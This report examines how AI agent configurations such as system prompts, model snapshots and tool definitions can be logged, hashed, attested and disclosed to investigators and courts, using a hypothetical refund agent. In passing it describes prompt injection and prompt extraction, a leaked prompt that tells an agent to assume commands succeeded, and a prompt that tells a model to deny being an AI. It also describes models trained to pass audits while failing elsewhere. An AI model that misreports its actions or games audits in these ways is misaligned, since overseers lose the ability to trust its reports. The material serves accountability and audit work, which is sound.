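An investigator who saw this entry would look at the shop's settings next. But the same rule might have missed the other two changes. The provider moved the alias on 7 October without any action by the software company, and the network edit on 13 October changed a firewall, not the agent's software. It is also hard to judge beforehand whether a change is "material". Anthropic's 25-word limit in Claude Code, for example, had seemed harmless in testing, so a developer who logged only the changes it considered material would have left it out.

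Trading law also connects individual events to code. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/590, a firm's report of a transaction must identify the algorithm that made the decision. The firm must give each set of code or trading strategy its own designation and use it consistently. A supervisor can therefore trace a suspicious trade to an algorithm, then check the firm's record of changes to it. The AI Act has counterparts to the transaction report and the change record but does not expressly require an identifier that links them.

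A trading firm also remains responsible when it buys software, so it can't blame its supplier for a gap. It must know enough about the product, and hold enough documentation, to comply. A similar rule for agents would give developers a reason to avoid model providers that won't disclose which model snapshot produced a response.

### Who keeps the record, and who may see it

| Rule | Who keeps or files it | How long | Who may see it | Version named? |
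|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs | Developer and deployer, each for logs under its control | At least six months | National authorities, on a reasoned request | No |
| AI Act, technical documentation | Developer | Ten years after the system goes on the market | National authorities and certifying bodies | Yes |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Brokerage firm, if it chooses | No period of its own | FINRA, in its supervision of the firm | Model version, as a suggestion |
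| SB 53 incident report | Frontier developer | No period for agent logs | State emergency office; exempt from public records requests | No |
| RAISE Act incident report | Large frontier developer | No period for agent logs | State oversight office | No |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The car's recorder | Until newer data replace it, subject to national law | Depends on national law | Yes, for every event |
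| EU algorithmic trading | Investment firm | Five years for order records; Article 5 sets no period for change records | Financial supervisor | Yes, through the algorithm's designation |

Articles 18, 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act set how long documentation and logs must be kept. Logs must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, but a developer could easily treat the minimum as the target. That developer could delete a log entry from 14 October 2026 in mid-April 2027, while keeping the documentation of the version that ran until the 2030s. Injured people generally have three years to bring a claim under the EU's new product liability directive, so the evidence of what a system did could be gone long before that period ends.

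The European draft standard has a better approach where harm is irreversible: it ties retention to the time needed to identify the harm and trace its source. German road traffic law makes a similar distinction, generally requiring deletion of an automated car's position and time data after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The software company could copy the German rule by keeping every configuration record for six months and extending the period whenever a customer or shop disputes a decision. The longer period should also cover the stored prompts and tool definitions.

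The AI Act would also require the hiring agent's deployer to keep only the logs "under its control". With the refund agent, the shop controls its own refund records, the software company controls the scaffold's logs, and the provider holds whatever it kept about the request. If the software company ran the hiring agent on its own servers, the deployer might hold nothing that identified the model. A rejected applicant would have even less, because the Act gives authorities access to the logs but not the people a system has judged.

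## Why do developers resist disclosing system prompts, and who can make them?

The refund agent falls outside the EU's AI Act, so the shop can't rely on a regulator to obtain the 14 October system prompt. It can ask the software company, which may well say its prompts are confidential.

Whether that answer is reasonable depends on who wants to read the prompt. The company's engineers can read it in the log. The shop, as deployer, would read it to settle a complaint. An investigator or a court could read it under a duty of confidentiality, and anyone could read a published copy. Developers have four main reasons for secrecy, which don't apply equally to all these readers.

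| Reason for secrecy | Developer's own log | Deployer | Investigator or court | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors could copy the prompt | Doesn't apply | Applies in part | Hardly applies | Applies |
| Attackers could use it | Only if someone breaks into the log | Hardly applies | Hardly applies | Applies |
| It could embarrass the developer | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| It contains personal or client data | Applies | Applies to other clients' data | Applies in part | Applies |

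### Copying, attacks, embarrassment and private data

A rival with the refund agent's prompt could easily paste it into its own product, although the wording may have taken months of testing. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) counts the protection of proprietary methods among the legitimate reasons for secrecy. The risk of showing the prompt to an investigator is small, because an investigator doesn't sell refund software. The shop could hand the prompt to its next supplier, but it needs to see only the sentence on late refunds and the empty `refund_days`. The software company can show it those and withhold the rest.

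Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept in *AISPA*, an audit of commercial system prompts, that secrecy helps protect a product against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. Someone who knows the exact wording can also look for gaps in it. If the refund prompt told the agent to pay at once whenever a customer mentioned a lawyer, publishing it would cost the shop money. The company would do better to delete that rule than to hide it, since customers could find it by trial and error. A delivery-date check written in code would stop a late refund even if the customer had read the whole prompt.

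Developers seldom cite embarrassment as a reason for withholding system prompts, but some exposed prompts are embarrassing. One in Lin and colleagues' collection reads "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Exposed prompts for Grok told it to play a "crazy conspiracist". Users' own prompts can embarrass them too. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, reported on the ChatGPT prompts behind an expert witness's report that defended 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over a fatal explosion.

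Of the four reasons, only embarrassment could tempt a developer to keep no record of its system prompts at all, because a court can't order anyone to produce text that no longer exists. It is also the weakest justification for withholding a prompt, since an embarrassing instruction is often the one an investigator most needs to see.

Private data is a good reason to redact, even in the developer's own log. When Neumann and colleagues cleaned a collection of prompts, they had to remove details such as the usernames and cities of the people who had extracted the prompts. The software company could withhold a customer's name and still disclose the refund rule.

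### What leaked prompts contain

Current models do not reliably keep their system prompts secret. Lin and colleagues assembled prompts for 88 commercial products entirely from public GitHub collections of leaked or disclosed prompts.

The audit sorted individual instructions into eight areas, such as honesty, privacy and the safety of the agent's actions, and labelled each one "protective" if it protected users or "problematic" if it worked against them. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the labels, six trained reviewers screened them, and three experts made the final decisions, keeping a "problematic" label only if all three agreed. The final set had 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones.

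Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 covered all eight areas. Thirty-four (38.6%) had at least one problematic instruction. That share was 67% among products released in early 2025, 19% among those released in the third quarter, and 29% among those released in the fourth.

Some of these instructions could explain an incident. One told the model to "assume the terminal executed the command successfully and proceed" if a command didn't produce the expected output. If an agent with this prompt reported that it had saved a file when it hadn't, an investigator who hadn't seen the prompt might blame the model.

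Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may contain too many products whose prompts are easy to extract or whose users are technically minded, and too few with strong protection. It isn't clear whether this makes the 38.6% figure too high or too low, since a company that guards its prompt well may have more to hide or may be more careful. The ranking of companies may also be skewed. Anthropic came first, with an average of 62.3 protective labels per product, but an Anthropic model proposed the labels, and long prompts have more room for protective instructions. The audit also covered only the wording of the prompts, not whether the models followed them.

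Leaked prompts are a poor substitute for logs. The collection's copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt had 102,000 characters, while a copy elsewhere that included the full tool definitions had 237,000. Two copies of the GPT-5 prompt overlapped by only 26.1%, because people had extracted them on different dates with different tools switched on. The people who maintain the collections repeat each extraction in separate chats to check that the text isn't hallucinated. Even a genuine copy would not show what a particular customer's agent received at a given time.

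Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit prompts to independent auditors before launch, and that the public sees only whether a prompt passed. This answers the worries about copying and attacks, but a check before launch soon goes out of date. An auditor who had approved the refund prompt in September would have seen the number 30, which the software company replaced on 12 October. The auditor would need to see each new version, or at least have access to the developer's stored history.

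### What users want to see

To study disclosure from the users' side, Neumann and colleagues first analysed 1,309 system prompts from official sources and community collections. They found seven recurring topics, including the AI's role, communication style and safety rules. They then surveyed 109 people, showing them real examples from these topics and asking what they would want to know and when.

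In the survey, 67.9% of respondents definitely wanted some form of transparency and another 21.1% wanted it in certain situations. Some of the second group mentioned legal, medical or financial advice, and others wanted to see the prompt when the AI had refused a harmless request. The full prompt was the most popular form of disclosure (27%), just ahead of a summary (23%). About 55% wanted information when the system was updated, and an investigator would want it then too.

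Most respondents wanted disclosure, even though many accepted arguments for secrecy. About 73% accepted that publishing prompts carries security risks, and 57% accepted that it could lead to misuse. The least accepted reasons for secrecy were protecting the company's brand and avoiding legal liability.

The sample was small, and 91% of the respondents used AI at least weekly. Their answers also didn't commit them to anything, so the survey can't show how many people would read a 30,000-character prompt. Developers who build on a product might well read it. Willison (2025) argues that a company that hides its agent's prompt and tool descriptions withholds its most useful documentation from its most sophisticated users.

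### What companies publish

Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, when Benzinga's *Google, Amazon-Backed OpenAI-Rival Anthropic Releases 'System Prompts' That Run Claude* reported the change. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes only the version of the core prompt that it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and that updates to these prompts don't apply to the API. So the pages wouldn't help anyone investigating an agent that a developer had built on Claude.

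Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes further gaps in Anthropic's disclosure. In September 2026 Anthropic did not publish the prompts for Claude Code or its Cowork agent. Claude Fable 5.1 described rules for ending an abusive conversation that were missing from its published prompt, and attributed them to text that Anthropic adds when certain features are on. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist. In April, Willison had noted that the published text also lacks the tool descriptions, and obtained a list by asking the model.

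Even incomplete disclosure can help if it is dated. Anthropic changed the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 18 January 2026, three months after the model's release, and kept the old text online. Someone who noticed a change in the app's behaviour that week could compare the two versions before blaming the model. Willison runs a daily script that collects the published prompts and lists the differences.

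xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub in 2025, after blaming the "white genocide" replies on an unauthorised edit. In July of that year Grok adopted racist personas and produced hate speech, which Neumann and colleagues also trace to changes in its prompt. The repository's history contains several edits from the days that followed. On 9 July xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On 12 July it added a similar line, and on 15 July it removed a line that allowed vulgarity and told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

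Outsiders could date these edits to the day, which no user of GPT-4o could do when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's prompt that April. But a public repository contains only what the company puts there. If an employee edits the live prompt without authorisation, the published version stays the same, and only a log of the text the model received would show the difference.

OpenAI's practice varies by product. The code of its Codex command-line tool is public, and Willison found in April 2026 that a new feature worked mainly through two prompt files that anyone could read. But Codex users can't see the higher-priority system message that OpenAI's server controls. Neumann and colleagues had to rely on community collections for ChatGPT's prompts, while their official sources included Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft. Microsoft publishes prompt templates, but training material on one of its sites advises developers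 to have their models decline requests for the prompt because it is "confidential and permanent".

Lin and colleagues likewise took the prompts of coding agents such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin from community collections. Developers can't easily keep a prompt secret when the scaffold runs on the customer's machine. A company that uses Claude Code, for example, can log each full request, which gives it better evidence than a published prompt would.

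### What US agencies can ask for

The US government can obtain system prompts as a customer. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-26-04 from the Office of Management and Budget, set out the rules on 11 December 2025. The memorandum implements an executive order that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

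Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way to report bad outputs, and summary documentation on the model, system or data. Depending on how an agency plans to use the model, it can also ask for more, including system-level prompts that guide the model's answers, especially where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. If the vendor is a reseller, the agency can also ask about any system prompts, filters or further training the reseller has added.

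The memorandum tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, but it gives no similar warning about prompts. This omission weakens the claim that a prompt is too sensitive for any outsider to read, though letting an agency read it under a contract is very different from publishing it.

The executive order also gives vendors a reason to disclose their system prompts. It forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor whose system prompt contains such a judgment could comply by showing users the prompt.

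The memorandum would be less useful after an incident, because it is meant for detecting political bias before and during a purchase. It doesn't tell vendors to keep old prompts or to say which one was in use on a given day. It only suggests that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features. It doesn't cover national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

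### An expert's prompts in court

Courts can go further, because they can order people to hand over evidence. The leading US example concerns prompts that a research team wrote, not a company's system prompt. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert witness is the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes. Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used GPT-4o on a private Microsoft server to find relevant documents among those the companies had produced, and Shell asked for the prompts.

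On 18 May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered CLF to disclose them. Dechert, a law firm, describes the three objections that the judge rejected:

- CLF argued that the prompts were outside the scope of discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant evidence. The judge held that an expert's method is open to discovery, and that filtering the documents was part of the method.
- CLF argued that the two sides had agreed to exempt experts' notes. The judge found that the agreement did not clearly cover AI prompts.
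- CLF said that the team had used "search terms" and not prompts. But Kaurov had used the word "prompts" in a sworn declaration.

CLF objected to the order, and the district judge suspended it during the review. On 20 November the judge upheld it in full. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), the judge gave a second reason for disclosure: the prompts helped determine which documents Oreskes read, so they are part of the basis for her opinions, and her report had to disclose that basis. CLF has until 18 December 2026 to comply.

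CLF may have little to hand over. It told Shell in August 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, and E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports CLF's argument that the order demanded material that does not exist. The order allows CLF to swear that there are no prompts to produce, but the court could punish it if that turned out to be false. Without the prompts, Shell can't check whether a different wording would have found different documents, and CLF can't prove that its expert's search was fair.

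A ruling about an expert's method doesn't oblige software companies to reveal their system prompts, and other courts don't have to follow it. The reasoning could still apply to agents, because the instructions given to a model are part of how it reached its result. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026), expects broad demands for prompt histories and system instructions, even where nobody kept them in the ordinary course of business.

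Using AI doesn't create a special right to secrecy either. Arnold & Porter (2026), another law firm, explains that US courts apply the usual tests, such as whether someone prepared the material in anticipation of litigation. The software company wrote the refund prompt to run a product, so the prompt would probably fail that test.

Lin and colleagues cite a Shanghai case in which a court treated system prompts as evidence. The court sent two developers to prison after finding that they had written and changed the prompts to get round the ethical limits of an AI companion app.

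### Protective orders and trade secrets

A company that has to produce a prompt in a US lawsuit can ask for a protective order, which limits who may read the prompt and how they may use it. A strict order might give access to the other side's outside lawyers and technical experts but not to the other side's employees. Mayer Brown advises parties to propose terms for prompts and AI logs early in a case. For the refund agent, a strict order would let the shop's expert read the whole template without giving the shop a copy it could pass to a competitor.

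US trade-secret law works in a similar way. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing a prompt would end the protection, but storing it in a log with restricted access would not, and disclosing it under a protective order normally doesn't either. Companies have begun to claim prompts as trade secrets. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, sued its rival Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had tricked the tool into revealing its system prompt. A developer would have a weaker claim if its prompt had already been on GitHub for a year.

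A court can also refuse a request because it isn't relevant or asks for too much. In *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al* (2026), X and xAI claimed that Apple's deal to put ChatGPT on the iPhone unlawfully shut out Grok, and asked for OpenAI's source code. A magistrate judge in Texas refused in January 2026, finding that the code wasn't relevant to the claim and that, even if it had been, the companies would first have had to look for the information in less sensitive material. OpenAI had already supplied technical descriptions of the interfaces.

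The same test would probably favour the shop if it sued the software company over the refund. The sentence about late refunds is central to the dispute, the template is a few pages long, and no other document could show what the agent had read. A request for the company's entire scaffold code would be harder to justify, particularly if the log already recorded that the date check was off.

The software company could produce only what it had kept, and it never had the text that the model's provider added after receiving the request. The shop would need a separate subpoena to get that text from the provider, which may have deleted its copy by then. Even for the template, the shop would have to trust that the company had handed over the real text, unless the company had recorded a commitment to it before the dispute began.

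## Can a hash replace the full contents?

A hash can replace a prompt when the only question is whether two texts are the same. Most questions about the refund require the text itself, so somebody has to keep that too. The hash is still worth recording, because a shop that received it in October could detect whether the software company produced a different prompt in December.

### Committing to a prompt

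A hash used this way is a commitment. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes a commitment as hiding if it reveals nothing about the content, and binding if its maker cannot later match it to different content. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that commits to the model an auditor has approved, so that the insurer cannot later switch models undetected.

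A simple commitment hashes the content together with a salt, which is a string of random bits:

$$C = H(\text{salt}, \text{content})$$

For the refund agent, it would work like this:

1. On 12 October the software company releases prompt template v41. Its release program draws a random 256-bit salt, computes $C$ with SHA-256 and sends $C$ to the shop. The company keeps the template and the salt.
2. The shop stores $C$ with the date. It can't work out the template from $C$, or even confirm a correct guess, because it doesn't have the salt.
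3. During the dispute, the shop's expert receives the template and the salt, hashes them and compares the result with $C$.

The company can't cheat at the last step, because it has no practical way to find a different template and salt with the same hash.

The shop has to receive $C$ before the dispute, because if the hash exists only in the software company's log, the company could replace the prompt and the hash together. Some logs make this harder with a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so changing one entry breaks every later link. But whoever holds the whole log can recompute the chain. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore wants another party to hold a checkpoint, such as a copy of the chain's latest hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) builds on a design that periodically writes such a value to a blockchain. Emailing the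 latest hash to the shop every evening would be simpler and probably good enough for refunds.

### What a matching hash proves

Matching hashes mean matching text, so the shops that reported improper refunds could compare prompt hashes without seeing anyone's prompt. If someone later produces a text whose hash matches the logged one, it is the text the company hashed.

*Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), a study of how language models communicate in groups, shows that a hash can verify a copy but cannot recover the original. The researchers rebuilt their prompts from recovered templates and confirmed that they were right by matching their SHA-256 hashes to those stored during the original runs. But they had not archived the exact source code for every run, and a hash would not have let them recover it. No single version of the code fully specifies all the runs.

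An investigator can't tell from a hash why an agent acted as it did or which line of its prompt changed. Raising a refund limit from 30 days to 300 changes the hash, but so does adding a comma, and the new hash doesn't indicate how serious the change was. If the text is lost, the investigator can only hash old drafts and look for a match. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions as well as verify them. A hash helps with verification, but they need the full contents to reconstruct the decisions.

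A Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one, lets someone prove what part of a text said without revealing the rest. Suppose the refund template has 64 lines. The software company hashes each line with its own salt, repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left, and sends the root to the shop. To prove what the refund rule said, it later reveals that line, its salt and six other hashes, one for each level of the tree. The shop can then recompute the root without reading the other 63 lines. It still wouldn't know whether one of those lines told the agent to make exceptions, so its expert might have good reason to ask for the whole template.

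### Dates, key order and customer names

Recording the template and its values separately saves storage and makes a change easier to find. Because the refund prompt contains the date, a hash of the whole prompt would have changed on 14 October anyway, and the blank `refund_days` would not have stood out.

| What the log stores | 13 October | 14 October | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
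| Hash of the whole prompt | `41c9...` | `a07e...` | The prompts differ, as they always do |
| Hash of the template | `9b3e...` | `9b3e...` | The template stayed the same |
| Value of `refund_days` | 30 | [empty] | The limit was missing |

There is no point in hashing a value as short as `refund_days`, since the hash would be longer than the number.

Tool definitions have a different problem. They are usually in JSON, a text format in which the order of the named fields carries no meaning. These two lines define the same tool but have different hashes:

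```
{"name": "issue_refund", "description": "Refund an order"}
{"description": "Refund an order", "name": "issue_refund"}
```

If a software update reordered the fields, every tool would appear in the log as changed. The solution is to hash a canonical form, a single standard way of writing the same data, as the ai-tool-guard library does. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for signed API responses, uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which removes differences in spacing, field order and number formatting, so 1 and 1.0 give the same hash.

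A canonical form can also hide a difference in what the model received. If the provider passes the fields to the model in the order it received them, the two definitions above are different inputs. It is safest to store hashes of both the original and the canonical form. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for grant applications, with one hash for the original file and another for the cleaned-up text given to the model.

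Unsalted hashes of whole prompts can reveal the customer's name. An outsider who has the log, a copy of the template and a list of the shop's 10,000 customers can put each name into the template, hash the result and look for a match. With a 12 KB prompt, this means hashing about 120 MB, which takes a laptop roughly a second. An unsalted hash of the template alone is less risky, but it lets anyone who finds a leaked copy of the template confirm that it is genuine.

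A secret salt prevents both, but only if the company stores it away from the log. If the salt is in the same entry as the hash, the outsider adds it to each guess and still needs just 10,000 attempts. Guan's design has a similar limit. It lets the client add a random value, called a nonce, to the hash, but the signed response repeats the nonce in readable form. The nonce makes it harder to link repeated requests, but someone who has the whole response can still test guesses.

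Salting also makes matching harder. If each call gets a new salt, identical templates have different hashes, and nobody can use the hashes to group incidents. The software company could use one secret salt for each template version and a new salt for every personal value. Hashes would then match across runs on the same template version but not across refunds to the same customer.

### From the file to the model

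A hash identifies the text someone hashed, which may not be the text the model read. On 14 October the refund agent's template file had the right hash, but the scaffold turned the template into a rule with no number. A gateway or the provider can also change the text. A hash is more informative when it is computed closer to the model, and more trustworthy when whoever computed it had no reason to alter the text.

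Zhao illustrates this with an invented case in which an agent emails a document after a person has approved it. The agent's log, the server that recorded the approval and the gateway that delivered the email each hold a hash of the attachment. If the three hashes match, nobody has to rely on the agent's log alone. The refund agent has only the scaffold's hashes. Several proposals would add independent evidence, but most need the provider's help.

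#### Prompt registries

A prompt registry is a list of approved prompt versions and their hashes. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a framework for banks and other financial firms, recommends comparing the hash of the running prompt with the registered one. If they differ, the system raises an alert and suspends the agent until someone has reviewed the change. The framework checks the riskiest agents at every call, the middle tier daily and the lowest tier weekly. A weekly check could miss an edit like the length limit that Anthropic kept in Claude Code's prompt for four days. The paper simulates other parts of the framework but does not test the registry.

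*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) extends the check to the model and the tools, and refuses the request before the model runs if any of them differs from the approved version. The implementation is a simulation in which the comparison runs inside the same program as the agent, so someone who controlled that program could presumably disable the check. The check also runs only once, when a request first enters the system.

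A registry would catch an unauthorised edit like the one xAI blamed for Grok's "white genocide" replies, provided the editor couldn't also change the registry. It would not have caught the refund, because the company had approved template v41. *A2AS* (2025), a security framework for agents, suggests recording only metadata for prompts with valid hashes and logging the full request when a hash fails, which would save storage. That suits attacks in which someone tampers with a prompt. In the refund case every hash was valid, so the log would have kept only metadata about the call that most needed explaining.

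#### Signed request commitments

AEX adds evidence from the provider, or from a gateway that the developer trusts. It works in four steps:

1. The scaffold adds an `attestation` field to its request, along with a nonce if it wants one.
2. The provider puts the request in canonical form and hashes it to make the request commitment.
3. If the provider fills in defaults or rewrites the prompt, it can hash the final version in the same way to make an effective request commitment.
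4. The provider signs these values together with a hash of the response and returns them. The scaffold recomputes the request commitment from its own copy and checks the signature.

The signature would show whether the provider received the prompt the software company says it sent. The scaffold can also commit to particular fields, and the commitment then records which of them were absent. The refund agent left its reasoning effort unset, so a gateway that filled in that field would cause a mismatch. A gateway the developer trusts can make such changes openly by signing a receipt that links the old commitment to the new one.

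If the effective request commitment differs from the request commitment, the provider changed the request, but the hashes don't show how. They become useful if the shop obtains the final text by subpoena, because the provider would have to produce text that matches the hash it signed. However, the effective commitment is optional, and Guan says that AEX cannot prove that there was no hidden prompt or that the provider used particular weights. If the provider is dishonest, AEX proves only that the provider signed the statement.

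The processing overhead is small. In Guan's prototype, verification typically took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, although the prototype ran on one machine with a simulated provider. The main obstacle is adoption, because a developer cannot sign on the provider's behalf.

#### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. In a process called remote attestation, the processor hashes the code and settings it loads, then signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote checker sends a fresh nonce to make sure the response isn't an old one, and compares the hash with the approved value.

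Bicakci proposes a scheme for a funding agency that wants to keep its scoring rules secret from applicants but still prove that it applied the declared rules. Each evaluation would produce a signed record that links the application, the model, the rules, the prompt template and the score. An auditor could check the record without seeing the rules. Bicakci stresses that this would show which rules the system applied, but not whether the score was fair.

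The usefulness of a hardware measurement depends on what it covers and when it is taken. If the refund scaffold had run this way, its start-up hash would have been the same on 13 and 14 October, because it fetched `refund_days` later. The record would also have needed a hash of the finished prompt. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system that measures a safety filter at start-up and loads the developer's agent afterwards, so the measurement covers the filter but not the agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes one that measures more, including the agent's code, the models, the user's input and the result. To save time, it measures only the components added since the last check.

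The provider would also have to run the model on attested hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a test on an Nvidia H100 processor in which protected mode reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one. These slowdowns are tolerable, but the checker has to trust the chip maker's keys and software, and not every AI chip supports the method.

#### Proofs of inference

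A provider could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that a committed model produced a response, without revealing the model. These proofs take a lot of computation. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) estimates that one family of them needs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as running the model.

FlashProve-Next (November 2026) takes much less compute because it proves only a random sample of the model's computation. The provider publishes one value, `model_id`, which commits it to the weights, their numerical precision, its hidden prompts and its sampling rule. The model runs normally, and a separate program builds the proof after the response is complete. Anyone with `model_id`, the request and the response can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

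This comes closest to showing what the model received. The proof covers the provider's hidden prompts in full, not by sampling, so the provider couldn't change its added text without publishing a new `model_id`. An outsider could tell from the new value that the prompt or the weights had changed, but not which.

For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model, generating a response took 5.5 seconds and proving it took about 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long. Song suggests proving about 1% of responses, which would still roughly double the computation the provider has to do. At that rate, the refund would have had about a 1 in 100 chance of being in the sample. Song has also run the method on a model with 4 billion parameters, but with far fewer checks.

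The guarantee about the computation is weaker than the one about the prompts. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the computation on every response and still pass the check. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song has machine-checked much of the security argument, but the proof that the fastest version reveals nothing is unfinished.

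Some methods use fewer resources but give up part of the guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the model's internal values with a Merkle tree, then reveals a few of them along random paths from output to input. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. It can detect a substantially different model, but it reveals some information about the real one, so it suits open-weight models better than closed ones. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider stores about 1 KB for each token in case the user requests an audit, and can delete the data after a set time, so a shop that noticed the refund a month later might be too late to request one.

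The shop would also have difficulty with FlashProve-Next, because checking a proof requires the full request, which contains the software company's system prompt. The software company could check the provider, but the shop would need to see the prompt first.

### Committing to something that doesn't work

Even a perfect proof that the approved configuration ran does not show that the approval was well founded. Luck and colleagues studied methods that let an auditor certify a secret model's accuracy or fairness. In many of them, the model's owner can see the test data before committing to a model, and can then design the training data so that the model does well on the test and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data from the same source.

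The cryptography worked as intended, and the audited model was the one in use. Luck and colleagues examined nine recent certification methods and found six at least partly vulnerable. Their remedy is to ensure that the test data is independent of the model and its training data.

The software company's daily tests have the same weakness on a smaller scale. A developer who knew that the tests cover only refunds at 10 and 74 days could adjust the prompt until it handled both, but it might still fail at 31 days, when the decision is closer. To test a new template, the shop should get the commitment before choosing the delivery dates.

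### When a customer asks for deletion

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies should keep personal data no longer than they need it, and people can ask them to erase it. Exceptions include data a company needs for a legal claim. If the coat's buyer asked for deletion during the shop's legal dispute over the $189, the shop could probably keep the relevant records until the dispute ended.

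*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, argues that logging hashes of a tool's parameters and outputs instead of their contents would keep the log auditable while limiting the personal data in it. This would be the wrong choice for the refund. An investigator would have only a hash where the log now shows order 48213 and $189.00, and anyone who knew the order number could still recover the amount by guessing values until the hash matched. The unsalted hash would probably still count as personal data, because someone could link it to the customer with little effort.

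If the log keeps the configuration separate from the personal values, a deletion request affects only the values. The software company can store the customer's name and its secret salt outside the log, and put only the commitment (the salted hash) in the log. When the customer asks for deletion, the company deletes the name and the salt. The commitment stays, so the hash chain remains intact, but nobody can test guesses against it. The GDPR doesn't mention salted hashes, so a regulator could still ask for more. It would therefore be unwise to put even a salted commitment to one customer's data on a blockchain, because the company could never remove it.

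Keeping only a hash doesn't help when the personal data is also needed to explain what the agent did. If a memory saying "This customer expects quick refunds" had caused an agent to make a payment, deleting the memory would leave the company unable to show why the agent paid. The company would have to investigate before deleting it, and record a finding that didn't identify the customer.

### Who keeps the text

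There are four main ways to combine a hash with the text. The table covers the case where the shop received the hash when the company released the template.

| Question | Hash only | Developer keeps the text | Third party keeps the text | Full text in every log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did two runs use the same template? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is a text produced later the original? | Yes, if anyone still has it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
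| Which line changed? | No | Yes, if the developer cooperates or a court orders it | Yes, on the agreed terms | Yes, for anyone who can read the log |
| Could the wording have caused the payment? | No | Yes, by rerunning it | Yes, by rerunning it | Yes, by rerunning it |
| What if the developer deletes its copy? | There was none | The text is lost | The text survives | The text survives only in copies of the log |

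For the refund agent, the software company should keep the text and give the shop the hash. This protects the prompt from competitors and takes almost no storage, since the company stores each version once. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, with hashes and pointers in the log and the contents in a separate store. In a large system, even these log records can take up a lot of space. At 512 bytes per record, a system that handled a million runs a day with 1,000 records each would produce about half a terabyte of records daily. The refund agent would produce far less per run, since a refund takes only a few calls.

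This arrangement works only if the company still has the text when someone asks for it. A company with an embarrassing prompt might choose to delete it. The hash wouldn't prevent that, but the shop could show that a template had existed on 12 October and that the company could no longer produce it. Without a hash, the company could hand over an edited prompt and nobody would know it had been changed.

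An escrow arrangement, in which a third party holds the text, removes that temptation. Businesses already do this with source code, in case a supplier goes bankrupt. The software company would deposit each template, and the escrow agent would release it on agreed terms, such as a court order or the company's closure. An escrow agent that can read the text can check it against the hash on arrival, but one that receives only an encrypted copy can't tell whether it has the right text. Every new template also needs a deposit, so the scaffold should not run a template that has no deposit receipt. This is a lot of work for a $189 refund, but reasonable for the hiring agent, whose rejected applicants might need the prompt years later.

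Storing the full text in every log entry makes investigation easiest but carries the most risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log, with its tasks, reasoning and retrieved personal data, becomes a valuable target for attackers. Prompt templates add little to this risk, so it justifies limiting access to conversations but not leaving out the prompt.

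A hash alone is enough for a file that someone else reliably publishes, such as the weights of a popular open model. It is risky for tool definitions from outside servers, which change and disappear too often.
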